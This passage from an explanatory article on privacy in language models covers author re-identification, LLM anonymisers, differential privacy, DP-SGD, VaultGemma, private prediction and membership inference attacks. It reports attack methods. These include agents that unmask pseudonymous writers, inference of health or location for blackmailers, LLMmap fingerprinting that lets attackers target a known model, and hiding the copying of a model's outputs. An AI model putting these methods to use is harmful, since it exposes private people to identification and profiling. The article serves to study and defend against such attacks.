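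People who link their accounts publicly are likely to reveal more about themselves than those who are trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that their measured recall may be too high as a result. They did test one dataset that someone else had redacted, Anthropic's published interviews with 125 scientists. The agent apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists it tried, but the researchers had to check these matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

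An attacker who already knows who wrote a text, such as an insurer or a blackmailer, might want only the writer's health, income or location. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four language-model agents that inferred such details from pseudonymous posts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Deleting names can't prevent these inferences, because they draw on the rest of the text.

### Language models as anonymisers

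The same abilities can help writers hide their identities. Robin Staab and colleagues, who had earlier shown that language models could infer personal traits from Reddit comments, used the models to anonymise text. One model infers the author's traits and identifies the words that revealed them. Another rewrites those words, and the process repeats until the inferences become less accurate. In Keller's note, this might change "the only vet on Norra", which an ordinary tagger would leave alone, to "a woman who works with animals".

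Staab and colleagues found that this method protected writers better than commercial tools that remove names and similar details, and kept the text more useful. However, the method defends against the guesses its own model makes, so a stronger model, or an attacker who knows something else about the writer, might use clues the first model missed. Lermen and colleagues consider the approach promising but note that even these methods leave some revealing content.

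Their own Hacker News test shows that simpler uses of language models can leave people identifiable. A model removed the direct identifiers before the agent began, but the agent still identified two-thirds of the people. The model had been told to keep employers, interests and demographic details, so the test shows the limits of removing only direct identifiers. It provides little evidence about a model told to remove those details as well.

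Some careful anonymisation has held up. Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues gave language models court decisions with the names removed. The models could identify people from Wikipedia articles with the names hidden, but even the best struggled with the court decisions. The models had probably trained on biographies of the Wikipedia subjects, who are famous, whereas little may exist online about an ordinary litigant. The models were also older and worked without the web searches that made Lermen's agent effective.

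How well de-identification protects a person depends on what else an attacker can find. A hospital can limit the detail in a patient's note, but an attacker could still match the note to something the hospital doesn't control, such as a local newspaper story about a vet and a horse.

### Recognising the model behind an answer

An answer can also reveal which model wrote it. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models differed in the words and phrases they used most often and in how they formatted their answers.

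The classifiers could still identify the source model with accuracy well above chance after another model had paraphrased, translated or summarised its answers. Some of the differences between models must therefore be in the content of their answers as well as the wording.

Dario Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, a tool that identifies a language model by sending it chosen questions instead of waiting for ordinary answers. It distinguished 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may want to keep secret which model it uses, because an attacker who knows can use methods already known to work against that model.

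The provider of the original model usually has the opposite interest. If a rival trains a student model on its answers, the student may pick up the original's habits, which could help show where the training data came from. The rival, here the attacker, may then use de-identification to hide the copying, by removing the original model's name and rewriting its characteristic phrases.

Removing people's names does not stop this kind of copying. A student model can learn how to treat a broken wrist just as well from a note about Patient 4417 as from one about Maria Keller. De-identification also gives little protection against membership inference by someone who has Keller's original note, since the de-identified version keeps nearly all of its words. De-identification helps most when text about an obscure person leaks to a stranger who has little else to compare it with.

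## Differential privacy as a guarantee about training data

Differential privacy limits how much the invented medical note about Maria Keller, the vet, can affect the trained model. Unlike redaction, it gives her a guarantee that doesn't depend on what else an attacker can find out about her. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 for published statistics, and other researchers later adapted it to neural networks.

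### A limit on what one record can change

Suppose a hospital trains a model twice, once with Keller's note in the data and once without it. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce any of many different models. Training is differentially private if every possible result is almost as likely with the note as without it. Anyone who examines the finished model then has little evidence about whether the note was in the data.

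Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. Let A be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions and has to be tiny. A hospital that published one randomly chosen record out of a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, but the patient it picked would have no privacy.

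If δ is ignored, ε = 2 means that no result is more than e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely with the record as without it. By Bayes' rule, an attacker's odds that the hospital used the record can rise at most 7.39-fold. An attacker who starts with a belief of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) can reach 6.9% (odds of 7.39 to 99). One who starts at 50% can reach 88%, so ε = 2 is not especially strict against someone who already has good reason to suspect that Keller was a patient.

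The limit holds whatever the attacker knows. A newspaper story about a vet and a horse may raise the attacker's initial belief, but the model can still multiply the odds by no more than 7.39. Redaction offers no such limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that any further computation on the result keeps the same ε and δ, provided it doesn't use the original data again, so an attacker can study the weights for years without passing the limit.

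The guarantee covers Keller's record, not everything that someone could learn about her. If the model learns from other patients' notes that vets often break their wrists, an attacker can apply this to Keller whether or not the hospital trained it on her note.

### Training with noise

The usual method is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights), and moves the weights a little. DP-SGD changes this in three ways:

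- **Clipping.** The software computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example and shortens any that is longer than a fixed length C.
- **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise of typical size σC to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size B.
- **Accounting.** It keeps a running total of the privacy spent, because every step reveals a little more about the data.

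The direction used to update the weights is therefore

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise].

For example, a model might have two weights, a clipping limit of C = 1, and a batch of two examples. The first gradient, (3, 4), has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second, (0.3, 0.4), has length 0.5 and stays as it is. They add up to (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.7), the noisy total is (0.4, 1.9), and the average is (0.2, 0.95) rather than the (0.45, 0.6) it would be without noise.

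Clipping ensures that no example can move the total by more than 1, and the noise hides a change of that size. The noise ruins the update from a batch of two, but it would hardly matter in a batch of 1,000 examples that mostly agree, where the total might have a length of several hundred. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of a model trained this way, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore advise using a much smaller model and much larger batches than in ordinary training.

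The noise hinders training more in large models. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that if the overall size of the updates is kept at its usual level, the useful part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the layer width n grows, so a model four times as wide gets half as much useful signal from each step. The paper derives rules for carrying settings chosen on a small model over to a wider one, but its language-model experiments went no further than GPT-2.

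### One record or one person

The definition does not specify what counts as a record. It could be an email, a fixed length of text, or everything that one person wrote. Chua and colleagues used emails from the energy company Enron. The average sender had written 13.2 of the emails in the training data, and one had written 5,049.

If each email is a separate record with ε = 2, the simplest rule for groups gives someone who wrote k of them a guarantee of only ε = 2k. With two emails, ε is 4, and an attacker's belief that the company used them can rise from 1% to 36%. With 13 emails, ε is 26, and the odds can rise about 200 billion-fold, so the guarantee sets no practical limit. More careful calculations give somewhat stronger guarantees for DP-SGD, but the people who contribute the most emails still get the weakest protection.

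A developer can treat all of one person's text as a single record, for example by averaging the gradients of their emails and clipping the average. This protects everyone equally but makes the model less accurate. When Chua and colleagues limited each sender to ten emails and gave each sender ε = 8, a small version of GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 28.5 on new emails, compared with 19.5 without noise. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model's predictions leave for each token, so lower is better. An email in which a colleague mentions Keller's diagnosis still counts as the colleague's data, so Keller's own guarantee doesn't cover it.

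### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence had roughly a one in 25,000 chance of being used in any one step. Because an attacker can't tell which steps used it, a modest amount of noise was enough for the privacy guarantee.

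The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record. By the simple rule for groups, text that appears seven times has an ε of 14, which lets the odds rise about 1.2 million-fold. The guarantee is also weaker for long documents, because they span several sequences. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better wherever a developer can tell which user the data came from.

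To test for memorisation, Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from the training data and checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. VaultGemma never reproduced the text, unlike every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison, which sometimes did. The test used only one kind of prompt, but it is useful evidence about repeated passages, for which the proof guarantees little.

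The protection made the model much less capable. The table compares its scores with those of a similar model that Google trained without the guarantee, and with the largest GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

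Google puts the gap at roughly five years. GPT-2 was six years old and still scored clearly higher on HellaSwag, so that estimate is a little low.

VaultGemma's low TriviaQA score matters more because the model makes up wrong facts rather than saying it doesn't know, as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. The researchers had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2, which was released before those articles were written, scored 39.1%. No model in the comparison differs from VaultGemma only in privacy. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data, scored 50.3% but is twice the size.

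Google also built the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from real text without differential privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that target the tokenizer itself.

### Private training in 2026

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example of such a model in September 2026. Newer work has either produced better guarantees for much smaller models or applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning.

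Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best example of a stronger guarantee in a widely used product. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted text that only approved, publicly listed programs running in trusted execution environments can decrypt. Having all the data in one place lets the software spread each phone's contributions evenly over training, which reduces the noise needed. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people using the new model typed as fast as those using the previous one and corrected suggestions no more often.

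The privacy budget fell by about two-thirds on a scale called zCDP, from 0.641 to 0.215. By the standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7. An ε of 4.7 that covers everything a device contributes may still protect a person better than VaultGemma's ε of 2, which covers only a single sequence. But the largest model trained on the system has ten million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

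Companies that want a capable model usually start from one trained without differential privacy and apply DP-SGD while fine-tuning it on their own data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents Google's tools for this, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the approach to a programming assistant. The guarantee covers only the company's data, not the original training data. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model may have memorised personal details before fine-tuning.

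### Adding noise to the answers

DP-SGD protects the training data even from someone who has the weights. A provider that sells access only through an API may not need protection that strong. It can instead train ordinary models and add noise to their answers, which researchers call private prediction.

In a common design, the provider trains, say, 100 models on separate parts of the private data and has them vote on each answer. One record can affect only one model, so removing it changes at most one vote. If the vote is 90 to 10, the provider can add enough noise to hide a single vote without changing the winner, but at 51 to 49 the noise may well determine the winner.

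A privately trained model can answer any number of questions without weakening the privacy guarantee, because its answers are computed from weights that are already protected. Private prediction uses some of the privacy budget for every prediction, and a language model makes a new prediction for each token. PMixED divides a fixed budget over a planned number of tokens and, as that number grows, relies more on a public model that was not trained on the private data. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) found in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* that PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of the private data, and only 1% to 3% at a million tokens.

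A successor method reduces privacy loss by using only the public model for tokens where that loss would be high. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) reports answering 100,000 queries at ε = 5.248, with better predictions than DP-SGD. If each query produces one token, 100,000 queries are enough for about 200 answers of 500 tokens, which a busy service would use up almost at once.

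Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani largely avoid this drawback by using PAC privacy, a different guarantee. They train 128 models on overlapping halves of the data, secretly choose one as the real model, and add noise only where the models disagree. After a million tokens, an attacker who began with even odds could correctly guess whether a record was in the real model's half at most 51.08% of the time. But PAC privacy also has a limit on queries. In an example from *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026), an attacker starts with a one in 128 chance of success. At one setting, the proven upper bound on that chance is 9.4% after 10,000 queries and 100% after a million.

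Private text can leak even when the risk of membership inference is low. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a secret string in the data and made some of the models memorise it. Their system produced the string equally often whether or not the chosen model had memorised it. An observer could read the secret without being able to tell which half of the data was real.

### Measured attacks on membership

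A developer without a privacy proof can attack its own model to see what leaks. In the largest such study of language models, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with ten million to one billion weights. Their attack, LiRA, compares the target model's error on a passage with the errors of 128 other models, some trained on that passage and some not.

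AUC measures the attack's success as the chance that it gives a passage from the training data a higher score than one from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5. For models trained with one pass through their data, as is common for large language models, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, and only 0.553 for the billion-weight model. Training one model with ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

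Attacks that skip the comparison models need less computation, but they often do no better than guessing. Some had reached an AUC of about 0.8 in tests that compared older training text with newer text from outside the training set, so they may only have detected the text's age. A developer who ran a weak attack in a fair test would have concluded that nothing leaked, even though LiRA could find a leak in the same kind of model. MemGuard, which added noise without a proof of privacy, looked safe for a similar reason until someone tried an attack that ignored the model's confidence scores.

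An attack gives a lower bound on how much a model leaks and differential privacy gives an upper bound, but the two can be far apart. Ignoring δ, ε = 2 allows an attack AUC of up to 0.88, well above anything Hayes and colleagues achieved against models with no protection. On average, this guarantee therefore permits more leakage than the best known attack can find in an ordinary language model.

The guarantee is more useful for the few people whose risk an average hides. With ε = 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people whose records were not in the training data can correctly flag at most 7.4 in 1,000 people whose records were, however unusual those records are. This limit also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, which testing an unprotected model cannot establish.

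Membership tests are also a poor guide to whether a model will repeat its training text. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA was most confident about, 713 were in the training data. A 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these would have required more than 230,000 attempts.

Attackers have begun to pool weak signals from many records to find out whether a developer trained a model on a whole dataset. This method suits a publisher with 10,000 articles that each leave only a faint trace in the model. A differential privacy guarantee for single records offers little protection against it, because ε is far larger for the whole group.

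### Copied models, repeated facts and large epsilons

Differential privacy does not stop someone from copying a model. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes an earlier method, DistilDP, in which a privately trained teacher model generates synthetic text and a student model is trained on it in the ordinary way. Training the student requires no added noise, because it uses only what the teacher has released. A rival could copy a provider's model in the same way, and the patients in the training data would have the same protection in the copy.

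A model trained with differential privacy can also learn facts that appear in many records. A useful model needs to learn some of these, such as the capital of France. But if 200 islanders post about Keller's illness, their posts are 200 separate records, and the model may learn her diagnosis from them, because differential privacy gives a widely repeated secret no more protection than common knowledge. Scrubbing the data beforehand can catch some of these cases, so differential privacy and scrubbing work better together.

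The usefulness of a large ε is more disputed. With ε = 8, the odds can rise almost 3,000-fold, enough to raise a belief from 1% to 97%. In a 2022 review, Alberto Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argued that many machine-learning projects call their methods differentially private but choose budgets too large to guarantee anything. In their experiments, ordinary techniques against overfitting balanced privacy and accuracy better than differential privacy did.

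In 2024, Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr retested five defences that had no privacy proof, using stronger attacks and looking at the most vulnerable records. The defences leaked about ten times as much as earlier tests had suggested. None did as well as DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though DP-SGD's ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

Ramesh and colleagues provide further evidence that a little noise helps. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With noise at ε = 1,311, it learned only facts that appeared several times in each pass, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this took seven appearances or 30. An ε of 1,311 is too large to give a useful formal guarantee, but the noise still kept the model from learning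 the rarest facts. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency.

Both sides can therefore be right. DP-SGD with a large ε may be a good practical defence, but the evidence for this comes from experiments, so it needs the same testing against strong, adaptive attacks as any defence without a proof.
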